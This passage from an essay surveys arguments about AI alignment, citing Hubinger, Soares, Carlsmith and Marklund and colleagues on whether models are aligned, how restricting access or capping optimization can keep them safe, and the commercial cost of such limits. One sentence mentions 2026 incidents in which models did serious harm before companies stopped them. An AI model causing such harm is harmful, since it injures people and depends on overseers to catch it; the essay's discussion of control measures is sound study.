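Everyday experience with AI somewhat supports the critics. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Soares had written in advance that correct answers to moral questions would be weak evidence either way. He also conceded that people who doubt the prediction will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, which makes the prediction hard to test. The 2026 incidents don't settle the matter, because the models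 did serious harm but the companies could still stop them and study what had gone wrong.

Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a model can be safe without perfect values, as long as it behaves well on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. Developers can make such inputs rarer by restricting what the model has access to, but the model must still behave well the first time it receives one.

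Marklund and colleagues show that limiting a model's abilities can also help. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a measure with very little information about what people want can lead to better results than having no AI, provided the agent does not pursue it too hard. Developers can limit a model by stopping training early or by keeping its behavior close to that of an earlier version. Both methods can reduce how much the model achieves, so a developer who uses them may lose customers to a less careful rival.
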